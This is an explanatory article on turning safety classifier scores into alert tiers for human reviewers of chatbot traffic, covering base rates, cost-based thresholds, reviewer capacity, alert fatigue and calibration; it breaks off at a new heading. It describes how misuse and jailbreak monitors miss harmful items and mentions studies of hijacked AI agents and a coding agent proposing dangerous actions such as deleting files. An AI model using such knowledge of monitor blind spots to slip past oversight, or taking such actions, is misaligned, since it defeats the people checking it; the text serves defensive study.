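# Turning Safety Classifier Scores into Alert Tiers for Human Reviewers

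## Scores, thresholds and alert tiers

A safety classifier is a program that reads a conversation, prompt or post and returns a score for how likely the item is to break a rule. AI developers run classifiers on their chatbots' traffic to detect misuse, such as a user seeking help with fraud or a weapon, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Social media companies run classifiers on posts. Nobody can read all of this traffic, so companies divide the range of scores into a few bands and assign a response to each: a log entry for the lowest, routine review for the next, urgent review above that and, in rare cases, a report to the police.

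The classifier gives each item a score, and a higher score means the item is more likely to be harmful. A threshold is a score at which the treatment of an item changes. An alert tier is a band of scores, sometimes combined with a judgement of severity, that gets one defined response.

### From a score to an action

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three kinds of classifier: a general language model instructed to judge the text, a model trained specially for the job, and a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the chatbot's internal activations as input while it works. Probes need so little compute that they can run on everything. A full language model needs more compute and adds delay.

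The output looks much the same whichever form a company picks. OpenAI's free moderation service for developers returns an overall yes-or-no flag, along with a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that policies built on the scores may need adjusting when it upgrades the underlying model. Quality varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a summary measure of precision across all levels of recall (both terms are explained below) that ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

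In a hypothetical case, a user tells a chatbot that he is writing a thriller and asks, over a dozen messages, how his character could carry a gun past the guards at a named stadium. The classifier scores the conversation 0.84 for violence. That falls between the middle and high of the company's three thresholds, so the conversation joins the queue for routine review. Some hours later, a reviewer reads the messages around the flagged passage, checks the account for earlier flags and decides whether she believes the user is writing a thriller. If she does, she closes the alert. If not, she can warn him, restrict or close his account, or send the case to colleagues who decide whether to refer it to the police or another authority.

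Large developers publish procedures roughly like this one. Microsoft scores a customer's pattern of use on its Azure OpenAI service by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Authorised Microsoft employees may then confirm or correct the automated classification. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a similar procedure that ends with a right of appeal for the user.

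Some tiers block replies automatically, without human review. The filters described in Google's *Safety and content filters*, a manual for developers who use its Gemini models, erase a reply whose score is too high before anyone sees it. A mistaken block deprives a user of an answer but takes up no staff time, so a company may tolerate thousands of them a day if each is a small nuisance. When an alert is mistaken, a reviewer wastes time and reads a stranger's private conversation, and the user may never know. Blocking can also prevent harm, whereas a reviewer usually sees the reply after it has gone out.

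Some systems use intermediate responses. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back a reply while it runs further checks, and it cuts off an individual user when it has high confidence in a violation. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model named Cybersecurity Transformer, sent requests that scored between 0.3 and 0.7 to a second, slower classifier instead of a person. The second classifier handled about 34% of all requests in the test.

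### How likely, and how bad

A tier can express how likely an item is to be harmful or how severe the harm would be. An item can rank high on one measure and low on the other. Google's *Safety settings* guide to Gemini compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence might get a higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader might consider the second more severe. The filters described in that guide act on probability alone. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of a frame from a war film with a violence score above 0.8, which is a reasonable score even though nobody is in danger.

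Some systems score probability and severity separately. Google's cloud service gives each its own score and sorts each score into negligible, low, medium or high. One sample result for dangerous content has a probability of 0.95, which counts as high, and a severity of 0.43, which counts as medium. The security company Secureworks makes a similar distinction. Its *Detection Severity and Confidence* defines severity as the size of the potential threat and confidence as the system's certainty that the detection is accurate.

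Some alert systems don't separate severity from confidence. Microsoft's *Understand security alerts*, the guide to a product that watches company networks and cloud accounts, defines each alert's "severity" by confidence, so high severity means a high probability that an attacker has got in.

If one label combines likelihood and severity, a reviewer can't tell from it what she needs to do. Suppose two alerts are both marked "medium". One is almost certainly an insult, which needs no investigation and a light penalty. The other is probably a novelist's question, but there is perhaps one chance in twenty that it is a plan for an attack. It needs an investigation today, and a penalty only if the investigation turns something up. The reviewer may also draw the wrong conclusion from harmless alerts. A harmless "high" alert is evidence that the system is broken if "high" means near-certain, but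 she should expect a good many of them if "high" means grave.

A developer made this mistake in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, asking whether a sexual-content score of 50% and above meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt. The developer had read the score as how explicit the content was, rather than how likely it was to be sexual. One forum question is weak evidence of how common the mistake is, but labels like Microsoft's make it easier to make.

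### A million conversations a day

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful. At a given threshold, recall is the share of harmful items that raise an alert, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that raise one. Precision, called positive predictive value in research on alarms, is the share of alerts raised by harmful items. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. In the test of *CT0*, a threshold of 0.3 gave a recall of 88.9% and a false positive rate of 6.7%, while a threshold of 0.2 gave 95.5% and 16.2%.

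This example is invented and uses round numbers. A company's chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The company considers three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations caught | False alerts | Recall | False positive rate | Precision of all alerts above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 5,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
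| Middle | 60 | 200 | 60% | 0.02% | 23% |
| High | 30 | 10 | 30% | 0.001% | 75% |

At the low threshold, the classifier finds 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 5,000. More than 98% of its alerts are therefore false, even though it is a very good classifier by ordinary standards. Overall accuracy does not reflect this problem. The low threshold classifies 99.5% of conversations correctly, and a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% correctly.

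If the company uses all three thresholds at once, they divide the alerts into three tiers. The middle tier, for example, contains the alerts that score above the middle threshold but not above the high one. These are 30 harmful conversations (60 above the middle threshold minus 30 above the high one) and 190 false alerts (200 minus 10).

| Tier | Alerts a day | Harmful | Harmless | Precision | Alerts read per harmful conversation found |
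|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 40 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 1.3 |
| Middle | 220 | 30 | 190 | about 14% | 7 |
| Bottom | 4,830 | 30 | 4,800 | about 0.6% | 161 |
| No alert | – | 10 | 994,900 | – | – |

Each tier contains 30 harmful conversations, but finding them takes more than a hundred times as much work in the bottom tier as in the top. Another ten harmful conversations never raise an alert. The company would have trouble discovering these, because someone reading unflagged conversations at random would find only about one harmful conversation in every 99,000. Recall in live use is therefore mostly a guess, while precision is easy to measure because reviewers already judge the alerts.

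The general rule, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use in the same form, is:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

In this formula, precision depends as much on the base rate as on the classifier's quality. If half of all conversations were harmful, the low threshold would have a precision of 99.4%. If only 10 conversations a day were harmful instead of 100, precision in the top tier would drop from 75% to about 23% with the same classifier and threshold. Most of the alerts in that tier would then be false alarms, and reviewers would see no reason for the change.

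Published test results seldom reflect this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven earlier evaluations of detectors for AI agents under an attacker's control, and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test samples. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a random attack outscores a random harmless session about 88% of the time. They calculated that if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, still ten times the base rate in the invented example, precision would fall to 0.4%. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless traffic. At the 2% rate, it would be 11.7% against ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% against ones that were hard to tell from attacks.

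The 98.4% precision of the two-stage system in *CT0* can mislead, because it was measured on a test set of 2,000 harmful requests and only 210 harmless ones. At a base rate of one harmful request in 10,000, the system's recall of 94.4% and false positive rate of 14.8% give a precision of about 0.06%. Precision on real traffic would be higher than that, since the harmless requests in the test set were adversarial, but no plausible correction would bring it back to 98%.

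Security researchers have known about the problem for decades. Axelsson (1999) calculated that a system for detecting network intrusions would need a false positive rate of around one in 100,000 before an operator could put much trust in an alarm. The high threshold in the example has that rate, but it misses 70 of the 100 harmful conversations. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reports that rates in intrusion detection had improved only slightly since then.

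A high false positive rate can be bearable when there is little to check. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a company's use of a detector for malicious software packages with a nominal false positive rate of 10%. It produced 46 false alerts in 37 days, which took a few minutes a day to review. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends discussing false positives in relation to the amount of harmless material, so that readers can see the workload. Reporting counts also helps, because people tend to ignore base rates when they reason about classifiers, and according to *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022), working with whole numbers instead of percentages is a known remedy.

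Even a well-chosen threshold may produce more false positives than expected on new prompts. Developers often set a threshold by running the classifier over harmless prompts and choosing the score that only, say, 5% of them exceed. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) did this with a curated set of instructions, then tested prompts from real users. One jailbreak detector flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless user prompts, depending on the language model. Small changes to the threshold also had large effects. On one model, detection of one family of attacks rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

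### From the numbers to the reviewers

The would-be novelist's conversation scored 0.84 and landed in the middle tier, where about one alert in seven is harmful, so his score was not an 84% probability of harm. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match observed rates, so that about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are harmful. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups items into bins by stated confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and observed accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin. (Tehabsim and colleagues use "calibration" to mean setting the threshold.) A poorly calibrated classifier can still rank items correctly, which is enough to sort a queue but not to tell a reviewer how likely an alert is to be harmful.

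The design of the alarm also affects what the reviewer sees. A binary alarm has only one alert level, so in the example it would present all 5,090 alerts alike, at a precision of 1.8%, with the 40 best mixed in with the rest. A graded alarm, called a likelihood alarm system in the research literature, sorts alerts into two or more levels of likelihood.

People who receive many alerts, most of them false or unimportant, may start to pay less attention and respond less, which is called alert fatigue. The cry-wolf effect is narrower and means ignoring an alarm, or responding late, because earlier ones were false. Automation bias, by contrast, means accepting a machine's judgment without checking it enough. This includes assuming that a conversation must be harmless because the machine didn't flag it. In hospitals, an override is a clinician's decision to proceed despite an alert.

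Measuring these effects and setting thresholds takes more than arithmetic. Decision theory can derive thresholds from the harm each kind of error does and the hours reviewers have, if both can be quantified. Benchmark tests with known answers can show whether a score can be read as a probability. Laboratory experiments can show whether people respond better to graded alarms than to binary ones, and whether a machine's flag sways their judgement of a case, because they can vary the alarm while keeping everything else the same. But volunteers in short sessions are poor substitutes for reviewers who have done the job for years.

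Workplaces provide better evidence of how alert tiers and thresholds work in practice. Hospital records can show whether staff overrode fewer alerts after the hospital sorted them into tiers. Logs and interviews from security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's systems for intruders, provide evidence about which alerts people investigate when they cannot investigate them all. Social media platforms have changed their thresholds on live traffic and published some of the results.

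A correct alert may not prevent harm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) makes this point about video-call fraud, where a correct warning may come after the victim has paid, or the victim may disregard it. For chatbots, the evidence on whether correct alerts prevent harm comes mainly from AI developers' own accounts of what they did with the cases their classifiers flagged.

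## Theory: deriving thresholds from costs, harm and reviewer capacity

Precision falls as a company lowers its threshold, so the company has to decide how many false alerts it will accept for each harmful conversation it finds. Decision theory turns that judgement into a threshold, using how bad each kind of mistake is and the probability, p, that a conversation is harmful. The derivations below treat p as a true probability, but a classifier's raw score may not be one.

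### Acting or leaving a conversation alone

Suppose a company can either act on a conversation or leave it alone. Acting on a harmless conversation costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive. Leaving a harmful one alone costs C_FN, the cost of a false negative, or miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the company acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting costs no more than doing nothing when

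(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Rearranging gives the rule:

act when p ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. If correct decisions cost nothing and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. Only the ratio matters, so the costs can be in money, hours or any other unit. Under this rule it is often right to act on a conversation that is probably harmless. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

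The base rate does not appear in the rule, but it affects p. Elkan proved how to correct a probability when the base rate changes. The correction is equivalent to multiplying the odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old base-rate odds. Suppose a classifier was trained on data in which half the examples were harmful, and it gives a conversation a 99% probability of harm. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful in live traffic, the corrected probability is about 1%. The correction assumes that harmful conversations look the same in live traffic as in training, which is unlikely once users start writing new jailbreaks.

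*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) derives a threshold for a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer. It measures harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill, which is 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one, 5% for needless surgery and 0% for a healthy patient left alone. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers the harm by 80 points and needless surgery raises it by 5, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%. At that threshold the model finds 98% of cancers and wrongly flags 39% of benign tumours. The threshold with the fewest errors in the study's data is 31%, where the model finds 88% of cancers and wrongly flags 15% of benign tumours. Choosing it would mean treating a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad.

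Developers of safety classifiers often decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm without noticing. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model that scores risk from 0 to 100. Its users can choose a preset threshold of 20, 40 or 60, depending on how strict they want to be, or the threshold with the highest F1, which combines precision and recall. Muric and Minton (2026) point out in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* that, for calibrated scores, the threshold with the highest F1 is half that F1. If the highest F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 0.4, and the developer has in effect decided that a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio few people would accept for a planned attack.

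Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. In a well-known dataset on bank loans, refusing a good customer has a cost of 1 and refusing a bad one has a cost of 0. The bank lends nothing in either case, so its cash is the same and the two costs should be equal. An AI developer would make the equivalent mistake by counting a reviewer's time only for false alerts, since the reviewer spends time on true ones too.

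### Deferring the decision

A third option is to send the conversation to a reviewer, which defers the decision until someone knows more. The classic treatment is Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If a wrong decision costs 1 and deferring costs c, Chow's rule is to treat an item as harmful when p is above 1 − c, treat it as harmless when p is below c, and defer in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system defers when p is between 20% and 80%. Deferring only makes sense if c is below 0.5, because guessing has an expected cost of 0.5 even at p = 50%, where the decision is most uncertain.

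Doctors make a similar decision, with testing as an option between ruling out a disease and treating it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced. At the lower threshold, a doctor is indifferent between ruling the disease out and testing for it, and at the upper one, between testing and starting treatment. Both thresholds depend on the disease and the treatment. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

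Chow's band is symmetrical because both errors cost the same. For misuse, it would be asymmetrical. Suppose a miss costs 10,000, wrongly closing an account costs 1,000, and a review costs 100 and always reaches the right answer. Review then has a lower expected cost than either doing nothing or closing the account without review when the probability of misuse is between 1% and 90%.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class can do better. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, likewise calls the rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data. A company can partly avoid this problem by using its own review records. To set a threshold at p = 1.25%, it can look for the score at which about one alert in 80 turns out to be harmful, even if that score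 isn't 0.0125.

### Three responses

Real reviews are slower and less reliable than that. Suppose a harmful conversation that the company only logs costs 10,000. A routine review costs 100 in staff time and intrusion on the user, and leaves 2,000 of the harm because the reviewer comes late or makes mistakes. An urgent review costs 400 and leaves 200. The expected costs are:

- log only: 10,000p
- routine review: 100 + 2,000p
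- urgent review: 400 + 200p

On a graph with p along the bottom, these are three straight lines, and the best response at any p is the lowest line. Each threshold is the point where two of them cross:

10,000p = 100 + 2,000p, so p = 100 ÷ 8,000 = 1.25%

100 + 2,000p = 400 + 200p, so p = 300 ÷ 1,800 = 16.7%

The three tiers in the earlier example of a million conversations a day fall on different sides of these thresholds.

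| Tier | Average p | Log only | Routine review | Urgent review | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 75% | 7,500 | 1,600 | 550 | Urgent review |
| Middle | 13.6% | 1,364 | 373 | 427 | Routine review |
| Bottom | 0.6% | 62 | 112 | 401 | Log only |

With the cheapest response for each tier, the 5,090 alerts cost 404,000 a day. Giving them all a routine review would cost 689,000 a day, and logging them all would cost 900,000.

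A tier is useful only if it triggers its own action. Suppose a manager adds a fourth response, "priority review", between routine and urgent review, at a cost of 300 + 1,500p. It costs less than routine review only when p is above 40%, and less than urgent review only when p is below 7.7%, so it is never the best choice and doesn't need a tier. Splitting the middle tier into "medium" and "medium-high" is also pointless if reviewers do the same thing with both. Sorting the queue by score shows reviewers what to read first without another tier, and it keeps information that tiers discard. Wynants and colleagues likewise object that risk groups in medicine discard information, because everyone in a group is treated as having the same risk, but they accept that groups help when staff must act immediately.

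### The edge of a tier and its average

The averages in the table are good enough for choosing a response once the tiers exist. But to decide what score a tier should start at, the company needs the probability at that score.

Suppose 230 of the 4,830 alerts in the bottom tier score just below the middle threshold, and 10 of those 230 are harmful. Their average probability of harm is 4.3%, well above 1.25%, so they should get a routine review. The other 4,600 contain 20 harmful conversations, or 0.4%, and should stay in the log. This difference isn't visible in the tier's overall average of 0.6%. Moving the 230 alerts to routine review would cut their cost from 100,000 to 43,000.

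The opposite mistake costs more. The middle and bottom tiers together have an average probability of 1.2%, so a manager who thought a routine-review tier needed an *average* of 1.25% could send nearly all of both tiers to reviewers. The 220 good alerts from the middle tier would raise the average enough to include the 4,600 weakest alerts, which would then cost 500,000 instead of 200,000.

Hospital data suggest that badly placed thresholds do harm. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) compared death rates in intensive care with levels of creatinine, a blood measure of kidney failure. Risk should rise steadily with creatinine, but it peaked around 3.5 mg/dL, a round-number threshold in common scoring systems, and fell for sicker patients, who were more likely to get dialysis-type treatment. The authors suspect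 that patients below the threshold would have benefited from the same care, though the data are observational and cannot prove it.

### Rare catastrophes and common nuisances

The example so far has had only one kind of harm. Suppose that harms differ in size, but a routine review always leaves 20% of the harm and an urgent review leaves 2%. If a company uses the same review costs for every harm, its thresholds will differ greatly from one harm to another.

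| Cost of a missed case | Possible example | Routine review from | Urgent review from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Repeated insults | 12.5% | Never |
| 10,000 | The harmful conversation above | 1.25% | 16.7% |
| 1,000,000 | Plan for a mass attack | 0.0125% | 0.17% |

Urgent review is never worthwhile for insults, because even a case that is certain to be an insult costs 420 with urgent review and 300 with routine review. For attack plans, a chance of one in 8,000 justifies routine review. A single threshold for all categories would either overwhelm reviewers with insults or miss attack plans.

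The very low threshold is hard to apply reliably, though, because a company would have to read tens of thousands of alerts and find several real plans among them to learn whether the probability is really one in 8,000 or one in 80,000. The threshold also applies only to reading alerts. Referring a user to the police requires a much higher probability, because a mistaken referral can do an innocent person serious harm.

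Weather services face a similar problem but solve it differently. In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology give an example with warnings for strong wind, gales and storms, starting at 25, 34 and 48 knots. The penalty is 0.7 for a miss and 0.3 for a false alarm, so the forecaster issues the highest warning whose wind speed has more than a 30% chance of being exceeded. Using the same 30% threshold at every level makes sense if a false storm warning disrupts shipping more than a false wind warning, so that misses and false alarms get worse together at higher levels. In contrast, reading a conversation takes a reviewer about the same time whatever harm is suspected, so the threshold for review should fall as the harm grows.

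### When reviewers run out of time

These calculations assume that the company can buy as many reviews as it likes at a fixed price, but a real team has a limited number of people on shift. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes independent decisions from decisions under a quota, such as allocating intensive-care beds, where helping one patient means turning away another. When reviewer hours are the quota, the company should rank the possible uses of reviewers' time by expected harm averted per minute and work down the list.

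If a routine review takes 10 minutes and costs 100, and an urgent review takes 40 minutes and costs 400, both cost 10 per minute.

| Use of reviewers' time | Minutes | Expected harm averted | Harm averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine review of the top tier | 400 | 240,000 | 600 |
| Routine review of the middle tier | 2,200 | 240,000 | 109 |
| Upgrading the top tier to urgent review | 1,200 | 54,000 | 45 |
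| Routine review of the bottom tier | 48,300 | 240,000 | 5 |

Reviewing the bottom tier averts harm worth 5 a minute, but each minute of reviewer time costs 10, so it isn't worth doing even with unlimited staff. The other three uses of reviewer time need 3,800 minutes a day, or about 63 hours. If the team has only 2,600 minutes, it should give every top and middle alert a routine review and do no urgent reviews. This odd result assumes that an urgent review takes four times as long as a routine one. If "urgent" only means reading the conversation first, it uses no extra minutes, although everything else in the queue waits longer.

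A shortage of reviewer time affects the thresholds in the same way as a higher price per minute. If the price is w, the threshold for routine review is w ÷ 800 and the threshold for urgent review is w ÷ 60. The thresholds are 1.25% and 16.7% at the original price of 10, and 2.5% and 33% at a price of 20. At 60, the urgent threshold reaches 100% and the urgent tier disappears. Mathematicians call such a price a Lagrange multiplier. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train a system that divides cases between a classifier and a person. Whenever the system sends the person more cases than the limit allows, the multiplier rises, which increases the penalty for sending cases to the person.

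The right threshold depends on the queue, because one that suits a quiet night will produce a backlog when half the team is away. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) therefore propose sending a post to reviewers only if the expected harm of leaving it to the classifier, suitably weighted, exceeds a threshold based on the number of similar posts already waiting. They simulated 500,000 time steps with two kinds of post. Review capacity was high for 4,000 steps, low for 1,000, then high again. Their rule's losses stayed close to those of an idealised benchmark, while five rules that ignored the queue did much worse. One of the five adjusted to average arrivals and staffing, so knowing the shift pattern was not enough. However, the simulation assumed that reviewers were always right.

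Lykouris and Weng also point out that a classifier learns from reviewers' verdicts, but reviewers see only the posts it sends them. If it wrongly rates one kind of post as not worth reviewing, it may never receive the verdicts needed to correct the error. Their system reserves some review time for posts that are mainly useful as training examples.

Reviewers also differ in skill and capacity. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) simulated nine fraud analysts with different skills and individual workload limits. Assigning cases based on the analysts' likely errors, the costs of those errors and the workload limits reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average compared with other methods.

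Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 items in 100 runs for each of 900 pairs of thresholds, with reviewers reading everything between the two. When reviewers could read 20% of items, the best pair gave an F1 of about 0.93, and further review brought diminishing gains. The exact figure does not carry over to chatbots, because the simulation had perfect reviewers, calibrated scores and roughly equal numbers of positive and negative items. For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, reviewing 20% would also mean reading 200,000 conversations daily.

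### When more alerts mean fewer catches

Because of alert fatigue, which laboratory experiments have measured, the threshold can change how well a reviewer works as well as what she sees.

In the earlier example, the middle threshold flags 60 harmful conversations at a precision of 23%, and the low threshold flags 90 at 1.8%. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged harmful conversations at the middle threshold and 50% at the low one. They then catch 54 at the middle threshold and 45 at the low one. Lowering the threshold lets them catch 15 of the 30 newly flagged harmful conversations, but they miss 24 more of the 60 that were already flagged. They catch more at the low threshold only if they recognise more than 60% of the harmful conversations flagged there.

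This means the three lines are no longer straight, because each false alert now adds to the cost of all the others. It also gives a reason to use tiers. If the weak alerts go into a separate queue and reviewers still catch 90% of the harmful conversations in the main one, catching even 10% of the 30 harmful conversations in the weak queue raises the total caught from 54 to 57. The gain disappears if reviewers' boredom with one queue carries over to the other.

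*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the related effect of workload. A language model scored the risk of 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files, and actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a set capacity, after which reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

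| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse in each case. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The best shares are also specific to the test set, in which 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous by the author's own labels. If only one item in 10,000 were harmful, a team that reviewed 64% of the traffic would be exhausted before it found a harmful item.

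### Simulations of threshold rules

In *A Tale of Two Thresholds*, Nowak, Opalek and colleagues (2026) at the company Evidence Prime studied a rule with two thresholds using 160 Cochrane reviews. These are systematic reviews of medical evidence, and researchers who write them screen large numbers of titles and abstracts for relevant studies. In the simulation, one person did this screening with help from a classifier that could include a record, exclude it or postpone the decision. The researchers tuned the rule on 60 reviews and tested it on the other 100.

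With realistic human errors, recall was at least 95%, and only 2–3% of records remained postponed for manual review. When the classifier was deliberately trained on random labels, the share of postponed records rose to 12.6%, and recall was 97.5%. The rule sent more records to people when the scores were useless, as a deferral band is meant to do.

In another test, the simulated person tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier, and recall fell below 90%. Disagreements and postponements both stayed low, so a manager watching only those two numbers would have missed the drop. A deferral band helps with cases where the classifier is unsure, so it cannot correct a confident mistake that the reviewer repeats.

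Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied the two-action rule to network security. They assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%. They ran two classifiers on UNSW-NB15, a public set of network traffic with labelled attacks, and compared three ways of showing confidence to an analyst simulated by a formula. The simulated analyst escalated at a raw score of 0.5 in the baseline, at 0.7 in the condition meant to represent too much trust in raw confidence, and at a calibrated probability of 9.1% when the display matched the costs.

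| Classifier | Escalate from | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5, raw | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 0.7, raw | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 9.1%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 0.5, raw | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 0.7, raw | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
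| Random forest | 9.1%, calibrated | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The large savings are less impressive than they look because Chowdhury and Tanvir scored the rules with the same 10:1 ratio they had used to derive the winning threshold, which gave it a built-in advantage. They also changed the threshold and the calibration together, so the results don't separate the two effects. An extra safeguard, which escalated uncertain alerts with probabilities between 45% and 55%, had no effect because the rule already escalated everything above 9.1%. The table does show how poorly a default threshold of 0.5 can perform when misses are weighted heavily. It does not show that a better display changes what analysts do, and Chowdhury and Tanvir have only planned the 40-person study that would test this.

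### If nobody can put a price on the harm

The figure of 10,000 for a missed harmful conversation was invented, and a real company would struggle to produce a much better estimate. It can measure how long reviews take, but it never sees most of the harm it fails to prevent. There is also no agreed way to weigh a death against the privacy of a thousand strangers' conversations. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of when to send a language model's moderation decisions to people, based the cost of an error on the customers a business would lose. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so review would be worthwhile only when the model was at least 64% likely to be wrong. The calculation leaves out harm to people who are not customers. Even in medicine, where data on outcomes are far better, *The threshold model revisited* reports that clinicians seldom use the threshold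 model at the bedside and that physicians act above or below the thresholds it gives.

The objection is a good argument against precise thresholds but a weaker one against considering costs, because every threshold implies a cost ratio even if nobody has calculated it. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking people how many false positives they would accept to find one true positive. An answer of 16 gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 17, or about 6%, and a more cautious answer of 99 gives 1%. The company can then check whether its decisions change within that range.

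In the worked example, the choice of response for each tier is less sensitive to overestimating the cost of a missed case than to underestimating it. If the reviews still leave 20% and 2% of the harm, each tier keeps its response as long as a missed case costs between about 2,200 and 12,200. The estimate of 10,000 could therefore be more than four times too high without changing any tier's response, but if the true figure is just over a fifth higher, the middle tier should get urgent review. Chowdhury and Tanvir tried ratios from 5:1 to 20:1, and the cost-based rule remained the cheapest throughout. The choice of classifier can also depend on how common harmful content is. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of language models as moderators, one model was cheapest under most conditions, but another was cheapest when 5% or less of the content was harmful.

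A company can also avoid assigning a value to harm by setting a limit on false alerts and catching as much harmful content as it can within that limit. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares moderation models this way. With thresholds that flagged no more than 5% of safe items, its own model caught 78.6% of harmful requests, against 66.1% for the next best. Such a limit is easy to explain and test, but a percentage doesn't show the workload. In the example of a million conversations a day, 5% means about 50,000 false alerts, so a limit stated in alerts or reviewer hours would be clearer.

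Choosing a false-alert budget also implies a judgment about how many false alerts a catch is worth. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a chatbot's internal activations as the chatbot writes. On the data used to set the threshold for one chatbot, raising the budget from 5% to 10% of safe replies increased the share of harmful replies caught early from 77% to 90%. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, that would mean about 13 more catches and 52,000 more false alerts a day. Anyone who approves the larger budget is implicitly treating each extra catch as worth at least 3,900 false alerts.

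The remaining option is to set a recall floor, such as "catch at least 90% of attack plans", and choose the highest threshold that meets it. This suits catastrophic categories, where people may agree on what they refuse to miss even if they cannot agree on how to weigh a miss against a false alarm. The review workload can be enormous. In Turan's test, catching every dangerous action meant sending nearly every safe one to review. A company also has to know its recall to enforce the floor, but it mostly has to guess its recall on live traffic.

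Floors can distort decisions even when the numbers are known. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims each year to warn of at least 70% of dangerous fire weather while keeping false alarms to at most 40% of warnings. Taggart and colleagues point out that if a region is comfortably above the first target but failing the second late in the year, a forecaster who wants to meet both should stop issuing warnings unless she is almost certain, however bad the fire risk. With a fixed probability threshold, her decision to warn would not depend on the year's results so far.

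## Benchmark tests: can a classifier's score be read as a probability?

The thresholds of 1.25% and 16.7% in the worked example are probabilities, so a company can apply them directly only if its classifier's scores are also probabilities. Researchers have tested this mainly on guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. In most of these tests, the scores were too extreme.

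### Where the score comes from

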